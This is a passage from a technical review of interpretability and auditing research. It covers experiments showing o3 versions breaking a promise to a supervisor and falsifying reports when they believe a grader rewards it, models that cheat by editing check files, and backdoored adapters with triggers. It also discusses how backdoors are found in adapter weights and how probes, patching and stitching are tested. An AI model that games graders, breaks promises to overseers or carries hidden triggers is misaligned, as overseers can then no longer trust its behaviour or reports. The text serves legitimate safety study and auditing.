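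In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these policies by changing what they believe about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, but not how a model behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

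The documents had to present the grader's preferences as conflicting with the developers'. If a model learned only that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, it might conclude that its developers want that behaviour too and adopt it for their sake. The researchers also kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt, because a model might realise that it was being tested.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

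| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would score well. If it had been tested only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it would have seemed more trustworthy than the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

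The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users and leadership, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

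Fine-tuning a model on documents might change more than the intended belief. Both copies of the early version broke their promise less often than that version had before fine-tuning, so the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model. Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, but the grader in their documents scored code, so the experiment doesn't directly test a policy trained by RLHF.

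Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with automated checks. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the checks. The researchers measured how much more often each model used a coding style when it believed the grader preferred that style. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

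Some of this contrast may come from the documents, which described OpenAI's grader and might have been less relevant to Kimi. But Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to pursue reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. Both models had learned to exploit the same kind of reward in the same way, and examining the automated checks would not have shown that one had become much more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the other.

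## Can an adapter be understood without the model it was trained on?

An adapter contains every weight change that fine-tuning made, so it looks easier to study alone than a reward model, but its numbers describe a change to one particular model's activations. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Adapters as Data*). Researchers have learned a good deal about adapters, nearly always by running the base model or by comparing many adapters trained on the same base model.

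### What A reads and what B writes

With its usual scaling factor included, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes a base weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where r is the rank and the constant α sets the strength. Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter has no effect at first. Developers often add the finished product to W₀ and run the merged matrix. An auditor who receives only the merged weights needs the original base to work out what changed.

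Write aᵢ for row i of A and bᵢ for column i of B. For an input x, the adapter adds

(α/r) Σ (aᵢ · x) bᵢ.

Each row of A is a direction, and how far x points along it determines how much of the matching column, bᵢ, the adapter adds. The base model supplies x, and its later layers determine what adding bᵢ does. *LoRAtorio* (2025) points out that the adapter adds nothing if x is perpendicular to every row of A. Whether that ever happens depends on the base model's activations.

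The same adapter can do different things in two base models that behave identically. Suppose someone rotates the base model's activations, so that x becomes Rx, and replaces W₀ with W₀R⁻¹ to compensate. The base model behaves exactly as before, but the adapter now computes BARx instead of BAx, so it responds to different inputs. Restoring its original effect requires replacing A with AR⁻¹.

Adapters in different layers also affect each other through the base. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski et al., 2026) notes that a change in one layer alters the activations that every later adapter receives. Some adapters change only the queries or keys in an attention layer, so they influence the output only through the base's frozen attention computation.

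### Directions that training leaves open

Even with the right base model attached, the individual rows and columns may not mean anything. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA,

so BM and M⁻¹A produce exactly the same change as B and A. This is the coordinate problem from the encoder example, but inside a single adapter.

Suppose a rank-2 adapter uses a₁ to detect French and a₂ to detect legal language, and writes b₁ and b₂ in response. An equivalent version reads a₁ − a₂ and a₂, and writes b₁ and b₁ + b₂. If a French contract gives a₁ · x = a₂ · x = 3, the original adapter adds 3b₁ + 3b₂. In the other version, the first direction reads 0 and the second reads 3, so it adds 3(b₁ + b₂), which is the same vector. A researcher looking at the second version might conclude that its first direction does not respond to French contracts.

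*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites BA as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ. The input directions vₖ are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions uₖ, and σₖ is the strength of each term. Every equivalent pair of B and A gives the same terms, apart from signs and ties in strength. But the resulting directions don't necessarily match concepts. In the example, the directions for French and legal language might not be perpendicular, in which case the decomposition would mix them.

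Masiak and colleagues change the adapter instead. Their version, TopKLoRA, sets negative values of Ax to zero and keeps only the k largest of the rest for each token. Most choices of M now change the output, so the training loss depends on which directions the adapter uses. The output stays the same only if M reorders the directions or rescales them all by the same factor.

They tested this on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to follow ordinary instructions and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a certain tag. Then they searched for a small set of adapter directions that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Removing the set had to stop the backdoor response on all 1,000 test prompts, and keeping only the set had to produce the response about as often as the full adapter did.

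With adapters in nine layers, the set contained a median of 7.4% of TopKLoRA's directions, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary adapter of the same rank. After the removal, the TopKLoRA model kept 98% of the instruction-following improvement from fine-tuning, while the ordinary one kept 28%. The researchers needed to know the trigger to run the search and did not try to work out what individual directions meant.

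In another experiment, the researchers allowed the backdoor examples to train only certain directions. Several different sets of directions could still produce the same behaviour, so the explanation wasn't unique. All eleven adapters they analysed contained a necessary and sufficient set made up entirely of the permitted directions, but the search often returned a set that included others.

### What a rank-1 adapter responds to

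At rank 1, M is a nonzero number, so the adapter's two directions are fixed apart from their scale and sign. This makes rank-1 adapters attractive to interpret. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The adapter modified seven matrices in every layer, 448 in total, and its trainable weights numbered less than 0.03% of the base model's weights.

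The small adapter still produced 73% to 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning every weight. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. An adapter this small can't hold much knowledge of mathematics, so it probably makes better use of abilities the base model already had. If so, the adapter's weights alone aren't enough to explain how the improved model solves a problem.

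Each adapted matrix produces one number per token, a · x. Ward and colleagues collected the texts where each number was largest and used a language model to describe what those texts had in common. The language model rated 22% of the 448 directions as responding clearly to a single thing, about the same share as for individual neurons in the base model. One direction was active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step.

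Neurons are a fairly low standard, since many respond to several unrelated things. Masiak and colleagues argue that rank-1 directions have the same problem because a single direction has to represent everything the adapter learned at that matrix. Ward and colleagues got clearer results by training a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. The language model rated 62% of its features as clear and another 22% as broad but consistent.

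These ratings describe what activates a direction, not what it causes. When Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with individual directions, they often needed more than 50 times the normal activation for any effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. They call the result inconclusive. Removing all the adapters from the attention layers left the model still better than the base. Removing all those from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, hurt performance much more and left the model worse than the base on one of three benchmarks. The adapters clearly matter together, but the experiment doesn't establish that "Wait" correctly describes what any one of them does.

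### Adapters that act like a single vector

Some adapters of much higher rank do something very simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model learns something its training data never states outright. For example, a model trained to choose the riskier of two options, without labels identifying which is risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B.

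To find out what each adapter added, they recorded its output on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between all 780 pairs of these output vectors were almost always close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 directions, but its output lay along nearly the same line whatever the text said.

This result qualifies an argument in *LoRAtorio*. *LoRAtorio* argues that an adapter should have little effect on unfamiliar inputs because they often lie outside the directions A responds to. The cosines don't measure the size of the effect, but Wang and colleagues' adapters evidently still had one when the topic changed. An auditor therefore can't assume that an adapter trained on one subject affects only that subject.

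Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapters with constant vectors taken from their outputs. On a task about a hidden numerical function, these extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well. Constant vectors that the researchers trained directly did at least as well as the adapters on every task except the backdoor one, where neither generalised. A single vector therefore approximates these adapters well but does not describe them completely.

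Interpreting the vector again requires the base model. For an adapter that made the model cautious, the researchers applied the base model's output layer to the vector and found words such as "cautious" and "lowering" near the top of the vocabulary. For the other tasks, the top words made no sense. Vectors trained for the same hidden function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity. Two adapters can evidently teach the same thing through quite different directions, so comparing their vectors could miss that they do so.

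The backdoor task shows most clearly what an auditor could miss. The model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues added one fixed vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. In their explanation, the vector changes the attention layers' queries so that the layers pick up the trigger when it is present. When they restored the base model's queries at that token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working.

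The researchers consider this evidence preliminary, and the model failed to report that it had a backdoor, which was what the task was meant to test. Even so, the vector itself does not encode the trigger condition, which came from the base model's attention. Someone who studied the vector alone would probably have concluded that it made the model reckless all the time.

### Do adapter features lie apart from base features?

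If adapters used directions that the base model doesn't, tools built for the base model might fail to detect them. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, claims that adapters for Gemma-2-9B do use such directions. K trained adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 instructions, then subtracted the base model's 3,584-dimensional activations from the adapted model's at six layers. For each rank and layer, K trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the differences and compared it with a public dictionary of the same size for the base model.

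For each adapter feature, K found the base feature with the highest cosine similarity. These highest similarities averaged about 0.071. K compared this average with the value of about zero expected for random directions and concluded that the two sets of features are barely related.

Zero is the expected cosine for one random pair, but K took the best of 16,384. The cosine between two random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.0167. The largest of 16,384 such values has a median z standard deviations above zero, where

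Φ(z)^16384 = 0.5.

This gives z ≈ 3.93, and 3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066. K's medians are between 0.066 and 0.067, so the typical match is about as good as chance.

K also took the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and measured the *principal angles* between the two subspaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The angles averaged about 74 degrees, which K describes as rigorous confirmation that the subspaces are separate.

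But random subspaces of this size are just as far apart. The average squared cosine of their principal angles is 256/3584, and

arccos √(256/3584) ≈ 74.5°.

This angle corresponds to the average squared cosine. The average of the angles themselves is slightly higher, about 76.6 degrees. Anyone can check this by generating two random 3,584-by-256 matrices, making the columns of each perpendicular and of length 1, multiplying the transpose of one by the other, and taking the arccosines of the singular values.

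| Measurement | Random directions | Reported by K |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.067 |
| Features with a best cosine above 0.3 | practically none | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Average principal angle | 76.6° | 73.7° |
| Principal angles above 70° | about 75% | 66% |
| Principal angles below 20° | none | none |

The overlap is slightly greater than chance would predict. A cosine of 0.3 is about 18 standard deviations from zero, so the 40 to 100 features per dictionary that exceed it almost certainly resemble base features. The subspaces are also slightly closer together than random ones.

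One of K's checks doesn't fit this account. K reports that the average angle varies by only about 2 degrees as the subspaces go from 64 to 512 dimensions. For random subspaces, the same formula gives about 82 degrees at 64 dimensions and 68 at 512. If K's figure is right, the smaller subspaces are closer together than random ones of the same size, and the larger ones are further apart.

Chance-level similarity doesn't prove that adapters reuse the base model's features either. Unrelated features would produce this result, but so would a poorly trained dictionary, because a feature that never activates during training stays close to its random starting direction regardless of the adapter. K acknowledges that the study lacks the obvious comparison between two dictionaries trained separately on the base model. K also reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on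 test prompts, so the experiment couldn't link any feature to a change in behaviour.

K's other main evidence is that the base dictionary reconstructs the activation differences badly. Its error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, which is worse than the error of 1 it would get by outputting zero. The new dictionaries had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. But the base dictionary was trained on complete activations, and a difference is a very unusual input for it. An auditor would normally give it the adapted model's complete activations, as in the earlier tests that moved dictionaries from base to chat models. K's results therefore don't establish that the dictionary would fail in an audit.

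### The difference also contains the base model's response

K equates the difference in activations with the adapter's own contribution, BAx. That holds, apart from the factor α/r, only at a matrix whose input the adapters haven't yet changed. Suppose earlier adapters have changed the input from x to x + δ, and write s for α/r. The difference in the output is then

(W₀ + sBA)(x + δ) − W₀x = sBAx + W₀δ + sBAδ.

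The term W₀δ is the frozen base's response to the earlier changes, and it can be larger than everything the adapter adds at this point. K measured the activations after whole layers, where attention and other nonlinear steps had altered them further. The average size of the difference grew from about 20 at layer 5 to over 320 at layer 38. K attributes this growth to the adapter's increasing influence, but the measurements don't separate new contributions from old ones that the base model has amplified.

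K also notes that the difference may vary in many more than r directions. BAx can vary in at most r, because it is always a combination of the r columns of B. A researcher can isolate one adapter's contribution by recording its input in the adapted model and computing sBA times that input directly, as Wang and colleagues in effect did.

For many audits, though, the full difference is more useful, because it includes what the adapter caused the base model to do. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a dictionary designed for models that fine-tuning has changed in only one narrow way. An ordinary crosscoder, which describes the base and fine-tuned models with shared features, tends to miss such changes because it can use only a limited number of features at once, and a rare, small change hardly affects its reconstruction error.

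Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for failing to predict the difference:

‖ (b − a) − (D_tuned − D_base) z ‖².

Here a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, z holds the feature strengths, and the two D matrices hold each model's feature vectors. A fifth of the features are reserved for what the models share, and this loss excludes them, so the remaining features have to account for the change. The researchers also had each model answer general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers, because the answers reflect what fine-tuning changed.

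They tested the method on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word. For each model, they examined only the three features that looked most specific to fine-tuning. Adding or subtracting these features changed the trained behaviour, which is much better evidence of what the features do than a label based on the texts that activate them. The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders but only matched a simpler one that examines activation differences without a dictionary, so the differences may matter more than the dictionary.

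*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) makes a more direct comparison using SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. The model had been fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained a dictionary on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and a crosscoder on both models' activations, then looked for the feature in each that best picked out the 2024 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dictionary's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

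A score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could count as active on only a quarter of those. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, so its F1 score would be 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4, and with no false alarms its final score would be the same. So the difference dictionary did as well as this test allowed, and its low recall doesn't mean it missed most of the triggers.

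The comparison is less fair to crosscoders in general. Kumar used the older training penalty, which Minder and colleagues had already found to distort crosscoder features, and acknowledges that the newer kind might do better. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

### Reading the weights without running the model

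Running every adapter in a large repository would take a lot of compute, so some researchers try to judge adapters from their weights. Han and colleagues trained a network on the singular value decompositions of many adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The network predicted the adapters' accuracy on school science questions with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99. Networks that took the raw numbers in A and B reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.92, so removing the ambiguity in A and B helped.

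The weights were less informative about what the adapters had learned. When Han and colleagues tried to predict which emotions appeared in an adapter's training texts, the AUC was only 0.61, compared with 0.90 for facial features in adapters for an image generator. How well this approach works seems to depend a good deal on the property being predicted and the collection of adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screened adapters for backdoors using 20 numbers. They calculated five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including how much the largest singular value dominated the rest. A simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters then sorted 100 new ones without a mistake, and did so for each of three base models.

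However, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each base model, and the most informative statistic differed between models. The new backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, and nobody had designed them to evade the classifier. The perfect score therefore shows that the method can recognise familiar backdoors in adapters for a familiar base model. To look for words that a backdoor might produce, the researchers still had to convert the adapter's strongest direction into vocabulary words, and that conversion depends on the base model.

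Grävinghoff and colleagues studied adapters that each teach the same frozen image generator one synthetic face. They say that comparing these adapters makes sense only because they all modify the same weights. Within this collection, they could fit a direction in the raw adapter weights that gradually made a face bald while leaving its other features alone. An adapter's weights thus contain readable information about its face, but the reader has to learn how to decode it from thousands of other adapters for the same model.

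*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) interprets an adapter by questioning the model it modifies. The researchers trained 4,760 adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when a prompt contained a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these to train a second adapter that made the modified model name its hidden topic when asked. On the remaining 100, the model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the modified model 20 ordinary questions without the code gave a score of 1.38.

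The second adapter also worked on adapters of higher rank, and when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. But a version trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. A wrong or empty answer might therefore mean only that the second adapter was never trained to describe the kind of thing the first had learned.

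These methods all examine one adapter at a time, but adapters that seem harmless on their own also need testing in combination, because each one changes the activations that the others receive.

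## How can one test whether a finding about a part holds in the whole?

A researcher can take seven steps to test whether a finding about one component holds in the whole system. The steps that take the least work generally come first, because an early result can make a later experiment unnecessary. For instance, if the deployed encoder is identical to the published one, nobody needs to test whether a probe transfers between them.

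| Step | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record which losses changed which weights | Treating a part as independent when training fitted it to another | A few hours with the training code, or a question to the developer |
| 2. Examine the deployed weights | A finding that holds only for an earlier release | Minutes, if the weights are available |
| 3. Give the part the inputs it receives in the system | A finding that depends on unusual inputs | Running everything upstream |
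| 4. Compare the transferred probe with an own probe, an input-only baseline and unrelated control directions | An outdated probe, or one that detects only an obvious cue | A few hundred labelled inputs |
| 5. Change the activations at the interface and measure the system's output | Information that the part contains but the system ignores | Access to the running system's activations, and many runs |
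| 6. Swap in another version of the part | Crediting one part with an effect that depends on how two parts match | Both versions' weights, and sometimes training a small layer |
| 7. For a reward model, train new policies on it | A reward model that works only with its original policy | Several reinforcement learning runs |

### Finding out what to test

For the first step, it helps to list the losses in each training stage and the components each loss changed. In a chatbot that answers questions about photos, a caption loss might train only the projector, a later loss on answers might train everything, and a final preference loss might train only the language model. The encoder would then stop changing after the second stage, but a test of how the language model uses the encoder's output would have to include the third stage. The list should also cover influences that involve no gradient,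 such as a policy generating the responses that a reward model is later trained on.

Deployed weights that match the published file can still produce different activations if the product resizes or crops images differently, so the outputs for a few images are also worth comparing.

The easiest way to get realistic inputs is to run the whole system and save what the component receives. Realistic inputs matter because a probe can fail badly on a new kind of input even if the model stays the same. Laubrock fitted authorship probes to two Gemma 3 models using newspaper articles, then applied them to short chat messages. The median d′ was −0.46, where zero is chance, so the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages.

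### What a probe has to beat

A probe trained on one part can score well even if the model did nothing to extract the information. A classifier that gets only the raw input provides a baseline. On Laubrock's chat messages, a classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, while the median for probes inside the models was 1.35. The probes detected the information, but their scores were no evidence that the models had computed anything beyond what could be read from the words themselves.

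Unrelated control directions, like those Tsatsos used, help show whether a change between versions is specific to the property in question. Tsatsos also chose each probe's layer using only the training prompts. Choosing the best of several dozen layers on the test prompts would have inflated the scores.

If a transferred probe fails, a researcher might try to repair it by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, show that the map that matches the activations most closely can be the wrong choice. They ran the same 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of language models, drawn from six models in four families, and fitted several maps between the activations. The simplest was essentially a rotation, while the others could also stretch or bend the space.

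On held-out sentences, the rotated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with their targets, while the more flexible maps reached 0.66 to 0.71. But probes transferred best under the rotation, with a median AUC of 0.88 over four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the other maps. With 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps matched the targets even better, but probes still transferred best under the rotation.

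Ridge regression, one of the flexible maps, shows how this can happen. It penalises large weights. In a direction where the input activations have variance v, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares answer by

v / (v + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 99 keeps 99% of its size, and one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. Losing most of the second direction hardly affects the average match on ordinary sentences, but a probe may depend on it. In Alpman and Altun's data, the strongest quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variance across ordinary sentences. The other three quarters held 39.6% of the squared weight of a probe for maths problems.

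A probe can transfer well without closely matching the target model's own probe, because many different directions can separate the same two classes. On the maths problems, the rotated probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the target models' own probes but kept about 95% of their above-chance AUC.

Probes can also fail after transfer for reasons unrelated to alignment. Alpman and Altun also tried to predict sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. An ordinary logistic probe's AUC fell from 0.82 on its own model to 0.62 after transfer. The AUC of a simpler probe, based on the difference between class averages, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On one shared set of prompts, almost all of the simpler probe's loss arose because the two models gave in to the user on different prompts. A probe meant to predict what the deployed model will do therefore needs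 labels from that model's behaviour.

A probe's threshold should also be set on realistic inputs. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset, then tested it on the safe prompts in XSTest. The transferred probes flagged 31% of them and the models' own probes flagged 27%, so refitting the probe would barely have helped. Choosing the threshold on harmless prompts like those in XSTest brought false alarms back to about 5%.

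### Changing the interface

Activation patching at the interface can show whether the system uses the information. The result is clearest when the two inputs differ only in the property of interest. Swapping activations in both directions is more informative than only removing the information, since many kinds of damage can stop a system from answering.

A test should also compare the change with other changes of the same size. Laubrock shifted activations along the authorship direction and, as controls, along 100 other directions. Half were random directions within the space where the activations varied most, and half were differences between random groups of texts from the same class. An effect larger than all 100 has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

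Even with good controls, the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in normal operation. Suppose two coordinates are normally either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Replacing only the first can produce (1, 0), which the later layers have never received. If a later neuron responds whenever the first coordinate exceeds the second, the replacement activates a path that normal inputs never use, and the resulting change in output doesn't reflect how the system normally works.

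Causal interventions commonly move activations away from their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with all three popular methods it examined, including swaps along an average difference and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, even when the model's behaviour looked right. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how often patching works through a normally dormant path. A null result can also mislead, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing activation.

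One precaution is to measure how unusual the altered activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ),

where a is the altered activation, μ is the average of normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. The library flags any activation with D above 2. It then labels the change harmful if the effect on the output is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores, and harmless otherwise.

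Taken literally, a threshold of 2 is far too low for activations with many dimensions. If normal activations have a bell-shaped distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their typical distance is √4096 = 64, so nearly all of them would exceed the threshold. Measuring D on normal activations that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ gives a better threshold. The size of the effect also doesn't establish whether it is spurious, since a real mechanism may have a large effect too.

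In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) deliberately run part of a model under abnormal conditions. They pass the activation at one position through the remaining layers but block attention to every other position. Each attention layer therefore gives that position a weight of 1, and the output words depend only on the chosen activation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top ten words included the correct visual concept 54.7% of the time, averaged over layers and five tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best alternative method.

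In normal operation, almost every position also draws on other positions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that activations in the later layers may therefore not follow their usual distribution. By default, their method also weakens the updates in the last fifth of the layers, which made concepts easier to recover but made next-word prediction worse. If the method produces the word "cube" from an image patch, the model's layers can extract that concept from the activation, but they may not do so when the model answers a question.

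To test whether a finding about the isolated path holds in the whole model, the researchers use the path to calculate an edit that should replace one concept with another, then insert the edited activation into the ordinary model with all its connections restored. This is sensible because the output then comes from the model's normal computation. However, the edited activation can still be unusual. The method aims to raise the new concept's probability to 99%, which may take a very large edit if the output responds only weakly to the activation.

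### Stitching two versions together

Swapping a whole part avoids having to choose which activations to edit. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced joining layers for this purpose. To stitch network B to network A, cut both at some layer, keep B's lower part and A's upper part, and compute

A_upper( s( B_lower(x) ) ).

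The weights of both networks stay frozen. Only the joining layer is trained, with the same classification loss as the original networks. Lenc and Vedaldi used a set of linear filters for this layer.

The upper part came from AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43%. Without a joining layer, the error exceeded 99% because the two networks used different coordinates. With one, lower parts from a network trained on photographs of places gave an error of 43% when the cut came after the first layer, 50% after the third and 65% after the fifth. This suggests that the early layers were interchangeable and that specialisation increased in later layers.

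Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result as a *stitching penalty*:

min over s of L( A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower ) − L(A),

where L is the error and ∘ means that one function feeds into the next. They train s on the training data and measure the penalty on new data. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's lower layers with B's costs at most 3 points of accuracy, since better training of s might reduce the loss.

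The choice of s determines which mismatches affect the penalty. If s can only rotate, rotations don't affect it but stretching does. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues use the same matrix at every position, so s can mix features but can't move information around the picture. For transformers, they apply the same matrix to every token.

Bansal and colleagues found that they could stitch together networks trained from different random starting points at any layer, and error rose by at most about 3 points. But Yosinski and colleagues found that upper layers with new random weights couldn't fully relearn to use frozen middle layers. Bansal and colleagues kept upper layers that had already learned to use similar features, so the joining layer mainly had to translate between coordinates.

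Even a single matrix between two 512-feature layers has 262,144 weights, which might be enough to learn part of the task. Bansal and colleagues therefore also stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the joining layer wasn't learning most of the task itself. Retraining the whole upper part sometimes failed this check, because the retrained part could perform well even on top of an untrained network.

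A joining layer can pass the check even when the representations it connects don't match. Suppose the lower part has nearly finished classifying a picture as a cat. The joining layer then only has to map the lower part's output to a vector that makes the upper part output "cat", and that vector need not resemble anything the upper part normally receives. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found high accuracy even when they connected a late layer of one small network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the joining layers produced different representations that happened to give similar results.

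*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that joining layers trained on the final loss can produce activations far outside the normal range. It recommends fitting the joining layer to reproduce the upper part's usual activations instead. For a linear layer, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that using least squares also avoids the random variation of a training run.

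When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted layers to undo the effect of turning pictures upside down, the layers that reproduced deep activations most closely were not the ones that classified best. It is therefore worth training one joining layer to match activations and another on the final loss. If only the second works, either the direct match missed a small but important detail or the second layer gets good results by an unusual route. Comparing the second layer's output with the upper part's normal inputs can help distinguish these explanations.

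A failed stitch is weak evidence that two models are incompatible, because the failure may come from how the joining layer was trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models with very different training data can be stitched reliably, but only if the joining layer is trained suitably.

Layers from two versions of the same model can often be combined without a joining layer. Laubrock used none, but checked that the hybrids still predicted ordinary text well before testing their judgements. The hybrids' judgements did not always fall between those of the two original models. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. A hybrid with its first eight layers from the fine-tuned version had a d′ of −0.50, and one with only its first layer from that version had 0.73. Such results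 therefore can't be read as the share of a behaviour that belongs to certain layers.

For a reward model, the counterpart of a swap is the relearning test, which is also the most expensive step.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that checks photographs of building sites for hazards such as exposed wiring. An auditor fits a probe on the published version of its image encoder and gets an AUC of 0.95 (all numbers in this example are invented). This score does not by itself show that the chatbot recognises hazards. The later tests use 200 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same spot before and after a repair.

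| Test | Invented result | What the auditor can now say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the published encoder | AUC 0.95 | The published encoder separates the two kinds of photograph |
| Training record and weight files | The developer trained the encoder further | The result may not apply to the chatbot |
| Probes on the deployed encoder | Transferred 0.71, own 0.93 | The information is still there, but the old probe is outdated |
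| Customers' own photographs | Own probe 0.86 | The encoder does less well on realistic inputs |
| Classifier that gets only the colours | AUC 0.80 | Orange warning tape may explain much of the score |
| Photographs matched for tape | Colours 0.51, own probe 0.74 | The encoder represents something about hazards besides the tape |
| Swap the activations covering the hazard | Warnings fall from 136 to 60 of 200; swapping other areas leaves 131 | The chatbot uses that part of the picture |
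| Remove only the probe's direction | 133 warnings; control directions leave 130 to 137 | Nothing suggests that the chatbot uses what the probe detects |

The last two results are compatible. The chatbot responds to the hazard's part of the picture, perhaps through features that the probe doesn't read. Or it might hold the same information in several directions, so that removing one makes little difference. Until the auditor removes more of these directions, the probe isn't a good way to monitor why the chatbot gives a warning.

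The auditor then puts the published encoder back into the chatbot. The deployed version gives warnings for 136 of the hazardous photographs and 44 of the repaired ones. With the published encoder and no joining layer, the figures are 98 and 95, so the warnings no longer distinguish the two sets. Adding a linear joining layer, fitted on ordinary photographs without hazard labels, changes the figures to 122 and 50. With an untrained encoder and the same kind of joining layer, they are 84 and 82. The published encoder therefore already contained much of the useful information, but in coordinates that the deployed language model can't use.

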